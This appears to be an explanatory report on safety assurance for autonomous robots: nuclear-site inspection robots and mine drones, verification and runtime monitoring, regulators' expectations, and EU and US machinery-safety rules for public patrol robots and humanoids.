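The Manchester robot is a Scout Mini, a small commercial vehicle with four-wheel drive and a lidar. In the nuclear scenario from the regulators' workshop, this robot photographs set points in a radioactive room so that inspectors can study the pictures without going in. Abeywickrama and colleagues assume a detailed map, stable radiation and a charger outside the room.

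Putting the charger outside makes it easier to reach, but the robot then needs enough charge to get back out. If its battery runs out beside a waste container, someone may have to go in to retrieve it, even though the robot is used so that people don't have to enter.

The robot could also do harm without touching anything. The workshop's nuclear group noted that mapping errors could cause missed inspections. If the robot photographed the wrong container, it would still return with a full set of pictures, and a corroding container could go unnoticed until the next round.

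### Building the case

Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, wrote an example assurance case for an imaginary robot that surveys a pond of spent reactor fuel. They had input from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, and from Sellafield Ltd, which runs the site with most of the country's nuclear waste.

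The work starts with a list of everything that could go wrong when this robot does this job in this place, since analysing the robot alone is not enough. The pond robot might splash contaminated water with its propellers, break down where nobody can retrieve it, ignite hydrogen at the surface, or hit the pond wall or the fuel. The team then estimates how bad each outcome would be. Anderson and Dennis estimate that the collision would result in a radiation dose of less than 2 millisieverts, roughly what a person in Britain receives from natural sources in a year.

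Next, the team compares ways of reducing each risk. British law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator must take every reasonable measure to reduce them. Anderson and Dennis recommend the simplest measure that works. They also argue that a robot doesn't always need extra protection just because it is autonomous, since the hazard may be minor or something outside the robot may already control it.

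The case itself has a top claim, such as "this Scout Mini is safe enough to photograph these points in this room". Below it are smaller claims that together should make the top one true, each with an argument and evidence. A small case for the Manchester robot might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot will not damage a container or injure anyone by hitting them | A separate safety system stops it near obstacles, whatever the navigation software does | Hazard analysis, proof of the stopping rule, and physical trials at full speed |
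| The robot will always have enough charge to leave the room | It turns back at a set charge level | Discharge tests with an old battery, and a runtime monitor on the charge |
| High radiation will not disable the robot inside the room | It retreats when readings pass a limit | Sensor calibration, proof of the retreat rule, and simulated missions with sudden rises in radiation |
| The robot will reach a safe place if it loses contact | It follows a stored route to the door | Trials in which testers cut the link at many points on the route |

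The claims depend on one another. Stopping near an obstacle supports the first claim but may defeat the second if the robot waits until its battery runs out. The case therefore also needs an argument that the four responses work together, and someone has to decide which response takes priority.

### A separate safety agent

Anderson and Dennis considered two ways to prevent collisions. In the simpler one, flexible whiskers around the robot press switches that cut the power to its propellers. This is crude, but it has so few parts that engineers can estimate how often it will fail. Anderson and Dennis were reasonably certain that a site could use it straight away.

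The alternative was a software agent that could steer around the obstacle or reverse. It would act if either an image classifier or a separate sensor, such as ultrasound, detected something in the way. Adding the second sensor reduces misses, especially if the two fail independently, but increases false alarms. If each independently raised a false alarm 2% of the time, the agent would respond to one nearly 4% of the time. The tools for building such an agent to nuclear standards were not ready in 2023.

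Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a simpler agent for the Scout Mini. The robot's ordinary control system estimates its position, plans a path and issues speed commands. Because it uses probabilistic methods, it occasionally steers the robot too close to something. A separate safety agent has a single rule, which is to send a stop signal if it believes an obstacle is within 5 cm. A third program passes the planner's commands to the motors, but replaces them with a speed of zero when it receives a stop signal.

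The researchers sent the robot to three inspection points and back, in a simulated nuclear store and in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In the simulation, the agent had to stop the robot so often that the researchers changed the planner's settings, and the agent still had to intervene several times afterwards. In the laboratory, the researchers moved obstacles from their mapped positions into the robot's path, and the robot stopped every time. They don't give the number of trials, so readers can't use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

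The many stops show that the agent was needed, but Anderson and Dennis note that a guard that acts too often wears out its parts and tempts operators to switch it off.

The design also has a weakness that these tests would not reveal. The robot stops only when the safety agent signals it to, so if the agent crashed, the planner would keep driving with nothing to overrule it and no warning that the safeguard had failed. It would be safer for the agent to send an "all clear" several times a second, and for the motors to stop whenever one failed to arrive.

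The two systems are also less separate in the prototype than they were designed to be, because they share a computer and a lidar. A dirty lidar window could therefore blind both at once. Benjumea and colleagues say a final version should have separate processors and duplicate sensors.

### What the model checker proves

A test shows what a program did on one occasion. A model checker explores every state the program can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. Benjumea and colleagues checked the agent's actual code against this rule:

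G(*too_close* → F *stopped*)

G means "always" and F means "eventually". The rule requires that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it will eventually believe it has stopped. The agent passed, which rules out any sequence of events in which its own logic fails to respond to an obstacle it knows about.

However, "eventually" sets no deadline, because the model checker can't handle exact times. An agent that waited ten minutes would also pass. At 5 cm, even a short delay matters. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 17.5 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s. It could stop within 5 cm only if it were moving at 0.23 m/s or less.

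The proof also concerns the agent's beliefs, not the robot's physical movement. The agent adds "stopped" to its beliefs as soon as it sends the stop signal. If the signal got lost or the wheels slid on a wet floor, the agent would still believe the robot had stopped, and the proof would still hold.

The proof also doesn't cover the sensors. During the check, the agent receives ready-made beliefs in place of lidar readings, so the result doesn't show whether the lidar can detect a thin pipe or a shiny drum. The published code compares the lidar's shortest reading with 5 cm. A lidar measures distance from itself, not from the robot's edge, so unless another part of the software corrects for this, the front of the robot could touch an obstacle before the reading fell below 5 cm, and a model checker would not detect the error.

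The researchers used a different tool to prove that a stop signal always overrides the planner. The proof covers a simplified model of the intermediate program, but the robot runs a version written by hand in another language, so someone still has to check that the two match.

Model checking may not justify the effort for a single stopping rule. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do the same job. Model checking becomes more useful when the robot has to do something more complicated than stop, such as return to the door.

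### Radiation and battery

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated rover with 12 points to inspect in a nuclear waste store. The rover's software classes each radiation reading as green, orange or red. If the reading is orange or red, the rover's agent abandons the mission and heads for the entrance, where decontamination takes place. A model checker confirmed that whenever the agent believes the radiation is dangerous, it eventually sets off for the entrance.

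The researchers also found a loophole in one of their rules. It required that when the rover reached a point, it would eventually carry out an inspection, but it did not specify which point the rover had to inspect. A rover that skipped point 4 could therefore satisfy the rule by inspecting point 5. The researchers added a check on whether the agent believed it had inspected every point. Without this check, they could have proved the rule for a rover that missed inspections.

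Their tools also turned the specifications into runtime monitors for the messages between the rover's programs. On average over 30 runs, the monitors added almost no time to the mission, but they only detected violations. Blocking a bad command before it reaches the motors takes longer, and a monitor that only reports the command needs a person or another program to respond.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) includes the battery, which Luckcuck and colleagues did not simulate, in an illustrative model of a robot patrolling four points. Each move uses 20% of a full charge at full speed, or 10% at a slower speed, and the robot aborts the mission if it has less than 30% left. At full speed, four moves take the charge from 100% to 20%. The last move starts at 40%, above the limit, so the mission counts as a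 success, but the robot finishes with enough charge for only one more move at full speed. The model doesn't include the journey to a charger outside the room.

The limit should therefore vary with the robot's distance from the door, rather than being fixed, so that the robot can get back. If the way back takes two moves and the site's required reserve is 10%, the robot should turn back at 50%.

The same model has two radiation limits, and the robot slows down above the lower one. Crossing an area at half the speed doubles the dose to the robot's electronics, although the paper presents slowing as a way to reduce exposure. Slowing may still save energy and make collisions milder.

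Above the higher radiation limit, the robot stops and waits for someone to retrieve it, while Luckcuck and colleagues' rover returns to the entrance. Stopping avoids the risk of driving with electronics that radiation may already have damaged, but it leaves the robot where the radiation is worst and exposes anyone who goes in to get it. Returning seems better when the route is short and clear, with stopping as the fallback if the robot no longer knows where it is.

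### A mine drone that retraces its route

The Manchester papers contain little about lost communication links, but researchers at York and Oxford have studied the problem in underground mines. *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that a pilot flies into newly blasted tunnels too dangerous for people to enter. If the drone loses contact with the pilot, it has to return to its starting point by itself.

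Landing where it is would be a poor fallback for the drone, because the floor is uneven and nobody could safely collect it. A crash could be serious even in an empty tunnel, because the battery could catch fire and ignite methane or coal dust. The drone has no satellite signal to navigate by, and because its camera faces forward, it sees the tunnel from the opposite direction on the way back.

If the drone loses contact, it carries out the pilot's recorded commands in reverse. The route avoided every obstacle on the way in, so it should be clear on the way out. If the drone can't find a way home, it is designed to go to the nearest survey marker on the ceiling and hover there in case contact returns. If contact doesn't return, the drone eventually lands.

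Reversing the commands does not exactly reverse the path, because draughts and dust in the rotors push the drone off course. In a tunnel ten metres wide, a heading error of two degrees would take it from the middle to the wall in about 143 metres. Rock may also have fallen into its path since it passed. The drone can fly for about 15 minutes, and the return takes about as long as the outward flight, so it may not get back if it loses contact after more than seven and a half minutes.

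The one real error the simulation revealed was that the drone at first failed to reverse its commands at all. But Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated tunnel walls did not register collisions, identical runs gave different results, and the drone never used obstacle avoidance or the hovering fallback. They concluded that simulation was useful early on but might provide limited assurance for a mature design.

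In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) made the simulated tests more systematic by combining five conditions, such as whether the lights were on and whether a person was present, into 32 situations. In total darkness the drone flew round a corner and then hit a bar, which is worrying because mines are dark. The researchers also introduced faults. When they made the drone detect people three seconds late, it failed to slow down for them. When they gave it a false collision warning every 20 seconds, it hit a wall, which shows that false alarms can cause collisions.

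Testing all 32 situations would count as complete coverage, but only of those five conditions. Adding five more conditions, such as dust and falling rock, would raise the number of situations to 1,024.

A wheeled robot at a nuclear site has an easier task, because it can stop without falling and its room changes less than a mine does. Benjumea and colleagues have suggested, but not yet implemented, storing a route in the safety system so that the robot could return to the door even if its ordinary navigation failed.

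### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case describes a particular robot in a particular room, so it can become outdated when either changes. In the continuous-assurance paper, Abeywickrama and colleagues propose attaching labels to each claim. One label identifies the runtime monitor that checks the claim's assumptions, and another gives the estimated work needed to replace the evidence. If the monitor detects a violation, or a calculated confidence score falls below a set level such as 0.95, the claim is reopened.

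After a change to the robot, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They then replace the evidence for the last two groups, taking into account the cost and the importance of each claim to safety. For the Manchester robot, this might work as follows:

| Change | Claims that reopen | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The battery loses a fifth of its capacity | Battery | A discharge test and a new level for turning back |
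| Staff move a row of containers | Collision and lost contact | A new map, and a supervised round that includes cutting the link |
| The supplier updates the navigation software | Collision, in part | New driving trials, but no new proof for the safety agent |
| Radiation in the room rises | Radiation, and any claim that relies on electronics the radiation could damage | Tests of the electronics at the higher dose |

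As the navigation update shows, the main practical benefit of a separate safety agent is that engineers can change the complicated part of the robot often without invalidating the proof about the simple part, as long as the simple part stays the same.

A robot can change without anyone deciding to change it, as when its battery loses capacity. In the illustrative model, if the battery lost a fifth of its capacity, each full-speed move would use 25% of a charge instead of 20%. The robot would have 25% left after three moves and would abort before the fourth, on a patrol it used to complete.

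So far the researchers have built only part of this scheme. When an engineer edits and saves the list of properties to check, their software reruns the probability calculations and rewrites the matching part of the case. The engineer still has to add the labels by hand, and the runtime monitors are future work. The automation also creates a risk that if someone replaces the battery but forgets to update the model, the software will produce a new case that looks up to date but describes the robot with its old battery.

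Moving the robot to another site is a bigger change. After an earlier trial of AI regulation, ONR advised that when an AI system moves to a new operation, its users should assume its training data is no longer adequate. A classifier trained on photographs from one store would therefore need new evidence before being used in another.

### What six regulators asked for

The workshop took place in Manchester in September 2024. ONR attended along with the Health and Safety Executive, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority. Abeywickrama and colleagues kept the participants' answers anonymous, so readers can't tell which body asked for what or whether any disagreed.

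The bodies wanted the case to cover failures. They also wanted developers to start writing it early, while it could still change the robot's design, and to provide more evidence for more complex tasks. They said robots should be tested in simulation and then in restricted areas before wider use. The nuclear group added that hardware should compensate for software errors, which favours measures like the whiskers and switches on the pond robot.

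They also asked for tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent. The Manchester prototype could not yet pass such a test because the two systems share a lidar and a computer.

The bodies expect operators to be able to intervene, but in the continuous-assurance paper's design, the robot ignores operators' commands once radiation passes the lower limit. The researchers did this to prevent unsafe overrides, which is a reasonable concern, since an operator watching a poor video feed could drive the robot further into danger. A compromise would be to accept any command that makes the robot safer, such as stop or retreat, and block the rest. Operators would also need a way to take full control of a halted robot to drive it out, perhaps with a second person's approval.

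The regulators' request for maintenance and recovery plans may be the easiest to overlook. "Await retrieval" is a sensible software state, but the site still needs a way to retrieve the robot. It could keep a second robot that can tow the first, or attach a cable to robots on short routes. If the only plan is to send in a worker, the safety case should count that worker's radiation dose as part of the risk of using the robot.

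### What the nuclear regulator has accepted

According to *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2020), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had no guidance specific to autonomous systems at the time. Workshops with nuclear operators also found no standard good practice for developing robots in a way that people could thoroughly verify.

ONR has since chosen to regulate AI under its existing approach, which sets goals and leaves operators to show how they will meet them. The same principles therefore apply to AI as to any other technology. An operator with an unusual robot doesn't have to wait for a rule about that type of machine, but does have to work out how much evidence is enough, and may give up if the answer is unclear.

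The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took part in a five-year research project on nuclear robots and the safety arguments for them (ONR, 2024). It also set up regulatory sandboxes, trials in which companies and regulators work through a proposed use of AI together before anyone commits to it. In September 2024 it published joint principles on AI with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators, under which a system needs more assurance as its autonomy and the consequences of its failure increase.

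The latest sandbox looked at two applications. ONR (2026) concluded that operators could safely pursue a wider range of AI uses under the existing rules than the industry had first proposed. It is training more inspectors and finalising a handbook for future sandboxes, and plans to review in a year how use of the two applications has developed. It also commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study of how regulation could safely allow AI in nuclear operations. A companion route map for ONR sets out an assurance framework and an updated research programme.

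Benjumea and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that regulators or site operators would still have to accept their verification tools before anyone could use the Manchester safety agent at a real site. Outsiders can't easily tell what operators have approved, because operators write the safety cases for their own sites and seldom publish them in full. ONR could help by asking them to release a summary of each robot's safety case, with the security details removed.

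### A good case with weak evidence

A well-written assurance case can make weak evidence look strong. The best-known British example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

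Luckcuck and colleagues tested their rover's navigation in 47 simulated runs. On average it stopped 21.4 cm from its target, within their tolerance of 25 cm, so they concluded that it met its specification. But in the worst run it stopped 43 cm away, outside the tolerance, and a photograph taken that far from the right place might miss a crack. They also report a standard deviation of 4 mm, which can't be right, because the best and worst runs, at 8 and 43 cm, would by themselves make it at least 3.7 cm. A safety case containing only the conclusion "navigation meets its specification" would leave out both problems.

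Formal proofs can have the same weakness. The continuous-assurance paper lists a property that is supposed to guarantee an emergency stop whenever radiation is critical:

P ≥ 1 [F (*rad* = 2 & *sw* = 2)]

Here *rad* = 2 means critical radiation and *sw* = 2 means emergency mode. The formula actually means that every mission is certain to reach a point where radiation is critical and the robot is in emergency mode. It doesn't cover what happens each time radiation becomes critical. The researchers checked the robot's response to each radiation reading with another tool, so the mistake may be harmless, but a reader who saw only the description would think this property proved something it doesn't.

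The reply to the objection is that these mistakes are visible because the researchers published their claims next to their evidence. Without an assurance case, the same 47 runs might sit in a test report that nobody had connected to the risk of a missed crack. This reply holds only if somebody checks the claims against the evidence in time, and Haddon-Cave's criticisms came three years after the crash.

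Anderson and Dennis explain that British nuclear practice requires developers to show that they built the software well, and also requires an independent check of the finished software and its tests. The checkers should be free to run physical tests as well as review documents. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from an international workshop, describes a project on a robot arm for grasping space debris, in which physical tests exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation. For the Manchester robot, an independent team could unplug the safety agent in the middle of a run, cover the lidar with dust and fit a worn battery, without telling the developers which fault to expect.

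## Machine-safety rules for robots in public places

At a British nuclear site, the operator has to argue that each robot is safe for each job. A robot in a railway station has to meet more general rules, and its manufacturer does most of the work of meeting them before delivery. These rules suit wheeled robots fairly well but are a poor fit for robots that have to balance. The usual way to make a machine safe is to cut its power, and a balancing robot can fall when that happens.

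Suppose in 2027 a station in the EU buys a wheeled patrol robot about the size of Knightscope's K5. It will patrol the concourse by itself while a security company supervises it from another city.

### Which law covers the robot

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Robots that reached the market under the directive before that date can stay in service, so for some years identical robots may operate under different rules.

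In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the law treats AI in machines but kept the Machinery Regulation's start date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation could both have applied to AI with a safety function, such as recognising a person in the robot's path. The AI requirements will now move into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them in time to apply by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. For perhaps 18 months before then, the station's robot may have to meet only the more general requirements for machines.

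The Regulation exempts machines specially designed for military or police purposes. A bomb-disposal robot built for the police would probably be exempt, but a patrol robot that the manufacturer also sells to shopping centres probably would not be, even if it carried police markings. Machines for nuclear installations are exempt only if complying might undermine nuclear safety.

The manufacturer must first assess the risks, including foreseeable misuse such as children climbing on the robot. It must then reduce them in a fixed order, removing hazards through design where it can, adding protective devices against those that remain, and warning users about whatever is left. For the station robot, that means considering a lower top speed first, then sensors, then a warning sign. With most machines, the manufacturer then checks its own work, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark.

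### A supervisor with limited powers

The station robot would count as autonomous mobile machinery, which the Regulation defines as a mobile machine with a mode that ensures all its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". The manufacturer therefore can't rely on the remote supervisor to prevent collisions, which is sensible because a remote stop command would often come too late.

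The robot must instead work inside a protected enclosure, detect people, animals and obstacles near it, or do both. This robot has to work in a concourse that is open to the public, so it needs detection.

Where relevant, an autonomous machine must also have a supervisory function, which lets someone elsewhere receive information from it and give it a few commands. The supervisor can stop the robot, start it or send it to a safe position, but can't use this function to drive it around an obstacle. Anyone who steers the robot remotely counts as its driver, and further rules apply. For example, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time. The Manchester nuclear robot's safety agent had no such signal.

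The supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of the robot's movement and be alerted when something needs attention. The robot must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. This seems to rule out patrols with nobody connected, but it is less clear whether anyone has to be at the desk. The link can stay active while the supervisor is busy elsewhere, as happened with the officers who monitored Britain's passport gates. The Regulation describes the supervision as "non permanent", and its rules on the supervisory function do not limit how many robots one person can supervise. But it directs manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which favours alerts over hours of watching video.

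One clause allows the supervisor to use the commands, including stop, only while the supervisor can see the robot's surroundings and the robot's protective devices are working. If a manufacturer took this literally, a camera failure would disable the stop button just when the supervisor had reason to press it. The safest design is a robot that stops by itself as soon as the video or a protective device fails.

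A robot in automatic mode may also restart by itself after a stop, as long as this creates no hazard. A manufacturer would find it hard to argue that a restart after a suspected collision meets this condition. The K5 at Stanford Shopping Center resumed its patrol after such a collision.

### Robots that keep learning

The Regulation has extra requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". For example, a robot might learn that people usually step aside, and start to pass closer to them. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover foreseeable changes like this. The manufacturer also has to ensure that the robot stays within its defined task and area, that learning can't change its settings or rules in a dangerous way, and that someone can always correct it. In practice, the minimum distance from people should be set in a part of the software that learning can't alter.

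The manufacturer must also enable the robot to record data on its safety software's decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. A log of the software's versions must cover five years. These records could settle disputes about whether a robot stopped after it hit someone. But their only purpose is to let national authorities check compliance, and these provisions give an injured person no right to see them.

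An outside assessor, or notified body, has to examine some machine-learning systems. This depends on whether the system performs a safety function and whether its behaviour is self-evolving:

| System | Who has to assess it |
|---|---|
| A neural network that detects people, stops the robot and keeps learning | A notified body |
| The same network, fixed after training | Unclear |
| A conventional scanner that detects people, sold separately as a safety component | Its manufacturer, if it fully follows the relevant EU-recognised standards; otherwise a notified body |
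| A neural network that looks for abandoned bags | Nobody, because it does not protect people from the robot |

The second row matters most, because most machine-learning models stop changing before anyone uses them. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* (Intertek, 2025) notes that the Regulation never defines "self-evolving behaviour" and favours a broad reading, which may include pre-trained models that adapt their behaviour during operation. Intertek, a testing and certification company, has a commercial interest in more assessments, but there is a good argument for the broad reading, since a fixed network that fails to recognise a child is as dangerous as one that is still learning.

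The wording seems to fit the narrow reading better. The Regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life, which suggests change after the sale. Under the narrow reading, manufacturers could themselves assess most of the person detectors built into their robots. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) said in November 2025 that it expected the Commission to publish guidance on the Regulation during 2026.

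### Standards for robots among the public

The Regulation sets goals, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, the robot is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. EUROGIP noted in August 2026 that no listed standard yet dealt with AI in machinery.

| Standard | Robots it covers | Status | Main gap for a station |
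|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in homes and businesses | Revision at final-draft stage in June 2026 | No requirements for road traffic |
| UL 3300 | Service robots that run without a trained person stepping in | American and Canadian standard, published in April 2025 | Following it creates no presumption of compliance in the EU |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that have to balance | Committee draft in June 2026 | Excludes places open to the public |

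The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as machines that help people at home. The revision extends to professional and commercial service robots, so it should suit a station patrol much better. According to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the revision bases safety requirements on the conditions under which robots and people may touch. It also covers contact forces, speed, stability and sensing. An earlier draft (ISO, 2024) had no requirements for robots in road traffic or for carrying passengers. If the station robot also had to cross the taxi rank, its manufacturer would need other evidence for that part of the route.

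The American safety company UL (2020) first issued UL 3300 as requirements for evaluating a robot's movement, fire and shock hazards, types of user and surroundings. Its current scope includes commercial robots that need no "instructed or skilled person intervention" to run (ANSI, 2025). The robot must not endanger people or its surroundings in normal use or foreseeable misuse, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*.

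UL Standards & Engagement's *Accounting for the Safety of People with Disabilities in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) adds that the standard includes provisions for "vulnerable persons", who are at greater risk of harm. This matters in a station, where a blind passenger may not notice a quiet robot and a wheelchair user may be unable to get over its charging cable.

Neither description gives a distance that robots should keep from passengers. ISO 4448-1, a technical report, covers robots on pavements and in other public areas. According to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), it introduces a "shy distance", the minimum distance that a robot should try to keep from inattentive, untrained bystanders. Other standards for mobile robots have engineers calculate the space needed to stop. A station can check a shy distance more easily, but the calculation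 adapts better to a robot's speed and brakes.

### One dangerous failure in a million hours

Standards also have to specify how reliable a robot's protection must be. ISO 13849, which covers machine controls, has five performance levels, from *a* to *e*. Each is a range for what the component maker IDEC calls "the average probability of dangerous failure per unit time". The term in the latest edition is average frequency, according to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. A failure is dangerous if the protection would no longer work when someone needed it, for example because a scanner had stuck on "path clear".

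A chart on Certifico's site shows how engineers choose a level. They consider whether an injury could be serious, how often people are exposed and whether people could avoid the harm. A 180 kg robot could seriously injure someone, and passengers are constantly near it. The robot needs level *d* if people could usually step out of the way, and level *e* if they could not, as with a toddler or someone asleep on the floor.

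The table shows the upper limit of each level for robots that patrol 12 hours a day, or 4,380 hours a year:

| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between failures for one robot | Failures a year among 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 2.3 years | 438 |
| b | 10 | 23 years | 44 |
| c | 3 | 76 years | 13 |
| d | 1 | 228 years | 4.4 |
| e | 0.1 | 2,283 years | 0.4 |

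A single robot at level *d* should therefore run for at least 228 years on average without a dangerous failure, but a fleet of 1,000 could have about four a year. Most of these failures would injure nobody, because an injury also requires a person to be in the robot's way before anyone notices the fault.

Manufacturers can't practically demonstrate level *d* by running robots. By the rule of three, they would need three million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take 100 robots running day and night more than three years. Engineers instead calculate the dangerous failure rate from how long the parts usually last, whether a second channel backs up the first, and how well the system tests itself.

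That calculation covers parts that break, but not working parts that aren't good enough for the job. A working lidar may not detect a glass wall, and the robot could drive into it without any failure that counts towards its performance level. A very rough estimate of the K5's injury rate in 2016, 29 per million hours, was far above the limit for level *d*. Yet Knightscope mentioned no broken part in its account of the accident behind that estimate.

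### When cutting the power is dangerous

When someone presses the emergency stop button on a wheeled robot, the motors lose power, the brakes engage, and the robot stays where it is. Under the Regulation, the stop must hold until someone releases the button, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

The Regulation's section on stopping does not apply to a machine's travelling function, which has its own rules on braking. The Regulation may therefore not require an emergency stop button on a patrol robot with no arms. A station would still be unwise to buy a robot without one, because passengers and cleaners need a way to stop a robot that has pinned someone against a wall. The button also lets an intruder disable the robot, so the supervisor should get an alert whenever anyone presses it.

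Now suppose the station buys a two-legged humanoid instead. Prather and Keller explain that such a robot isn't necessarily safe even with its joints locked and its power off, because a locked pose is generally unstable. The average humanoid in their data is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. If its centre of mass is halfway up, the energy released when it falls is

*E* = *mgh* = 66 × 9.8 × 0.815 ≈ 530 joules

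That is more than three times the energy of a K5 at top speed. If the robot toppled like a rigid pole of length *L*, the top of its head would hit the ground at √(3*gL*), or about 6.9 m/s. If its legs folded, it would land more gently, but it could still trap a child underneath.

The European Union's wording leaves some room for this problem. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and a machine doesn't need one if it wouldn't reduce the risk. Other requirements are harder for a humanoid to meet, such as being stable enough not to fall over and not creating a hazard when it loses power. But where the state of the art makes a goal impossible to meet, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close as it can, and competent manufacturers could disagree about how close that is.

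One remedy is for the robot to kneel before cutting its power. Some machines with heavy moving parts already keep their power on until they have come to a controlled stop. But people press an emergency stop when a robot is malfunctioning, and kneeling may depend on the same balance control that has failed. A separate controller could make the robot kneel, and dampers in its legs could slow its collapse if that failed too.

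Prather and Keller describe another approach, in which the robot stands nearly still when someone comes close, with both feet on the ground and in a pose from which it would fall away from that person if it lost power. The zone that triggers this could have a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for its movement. For the average humanoid at rest, that is a circle of about 8.3 square metres. This could work in a warehouse, but in a concourse with one person for every two square metres, about four people would be inside the circle. The robot would hardly ever be able to walk and might have no safe direction to fall. Prather and Keller offer the zone as an illustration, not as a rule they want standards bodies to adopt.

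### How to test balance

Performance levels are also a poor measure of balance, because a robot can fall even when every part is working, and its failure rate per hour depends on how often people bump into it. A humanoid that recovers from 99.9% of bumps from passengers would fall about every 100 days in a busy station with ten bumps a day, but about every 19 years in a quiet station with one bump a week.

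Prather and Keller therefore want standards to measure how often a robot succeeds in defined situations. Developers of automated cars face a similar problem and look for conditions in which a fully working system is still not good enough. For humanoids, the proposed tests include pushing a standing robot, walking it over uneven ground, having it carry loads, and making it fall to measure the impact. Prather and Keller acknowledge that testers could never cover every combination of tasks, and that nobody has shown a robot that passes would perform as well in real work.

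ISO 18646-5, a draft standard for legged service robots, describes ways to measure how well they walk. But ISO says the standard does not specify which aspects of performance to choose for a given type of robot, so a buyer would still have to decide which ones matter in a station.

Work on ISO 25785-1, the standard for balancing robots, began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. According to the proposal on the site of BSI, the British standards body, industrial sites were already using these robots, but no ISO safety standard dealt with their hazards. The draft covers wheeled robots that have to balance and robots with legs.

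However, ISO limits this standard to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It might therefore suit the four-legged robot at Ningbo's container terminal, but not a humanoid in a station or at a border crossing. The standard also excludes hazards from nuclear environments and explosive atmospheres. For places outside industry, ISO refers manufacturers to other standards such as ISO 13482. On stability, the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 refers to standards for wheelchairs, which do not have to balance on two legs. China's mandatory standards for humanoids are still proposals, so they would give a station little guidance either.

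### What a certified robot can still get wrong

Meeting every requirement would be good evidence that the station's wheeled robot is unlikely to run anyone over, but not that it can recognise an abandoned bag or tell an intruder from a cleaner. A robot could comply with the machine rules and still report nothing all year, or report every cleaner to the police. The K5 in Huntington Park had a help button that didn't reach the police, but it would probably have passed too, because that fault is not a physical hazard of the machine.

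The station therefore needs separate evidence about procedural safety. It could hide test bags along the route to measure the detection rate, and count false alarms over a few ordinary weeks. It would also have to agree with the guards and police on how they respond when the robot reports something. A guard who runs through a crowd because of a false alarm can hurt someone even if the robot never touches anybody.

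A security company that alters a robot after the sale takes on the manufacturer's legal duties if the manufacturer did not plan the change and it creates a hazard that requires new protective measures. The company must then assess the altered robot itself or, where the law requires it, bring in a notified body. Adding a heavy camera mast that made the robot likely to tip over could trigger these duties. New software for recognising bags probably would not, so the robot could become much worse at its job without anyone having to reassess it.

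### Voluntary standards in the United States

No US federal law requires a patrol robot to meet a dedicated robot-safety standard before it enters a station. Employers have a duty to protect their workers, and an injured passenger can sue, but UL 3300 is voluntary unless a local law or a contract requires it. R15.08, a US standard for industrial mobile robots, was the only safety standard in Prather and Keller's review that did not exclude robots that have to balance, but its stability checks cover only loads that are too heavy or too far from the robot's base.

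UL Solutions, which sells certification to UL 3300 and ISO 13482, tells manufacturers that showing a robot is safe can protect their brand and build consumer trust. Reputation is a real incentive when the buyer asks for a certificate. It is a weaker incentive to protect passengers, who bear the risk, because they don't choose the robot and few would know whether it was certified.

One chapter of Prather and Keller's report says that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before they work around the public or untrained people. The chapter on stability recommends gaining more experience with humanoids near people, without blocking them entirely for lack of a standard. These positions are compatible if the first robots work among trained staff, so that engineers can collect data on falls before the robots work around passengers.

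European manufacturers also assess most robots themselves, so the difference from Europe is smaller than it looks. But they take legal responsibility for the result, and the authorities can order a dangerous robot off the market even if it complies with the rules. An American station could get some of the same protection through a contract that requires UL 3300 certification and injury records for each software version, and lets the station end the lease if the robot hurts someone.

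## The EU AI Act on screening and human oversight

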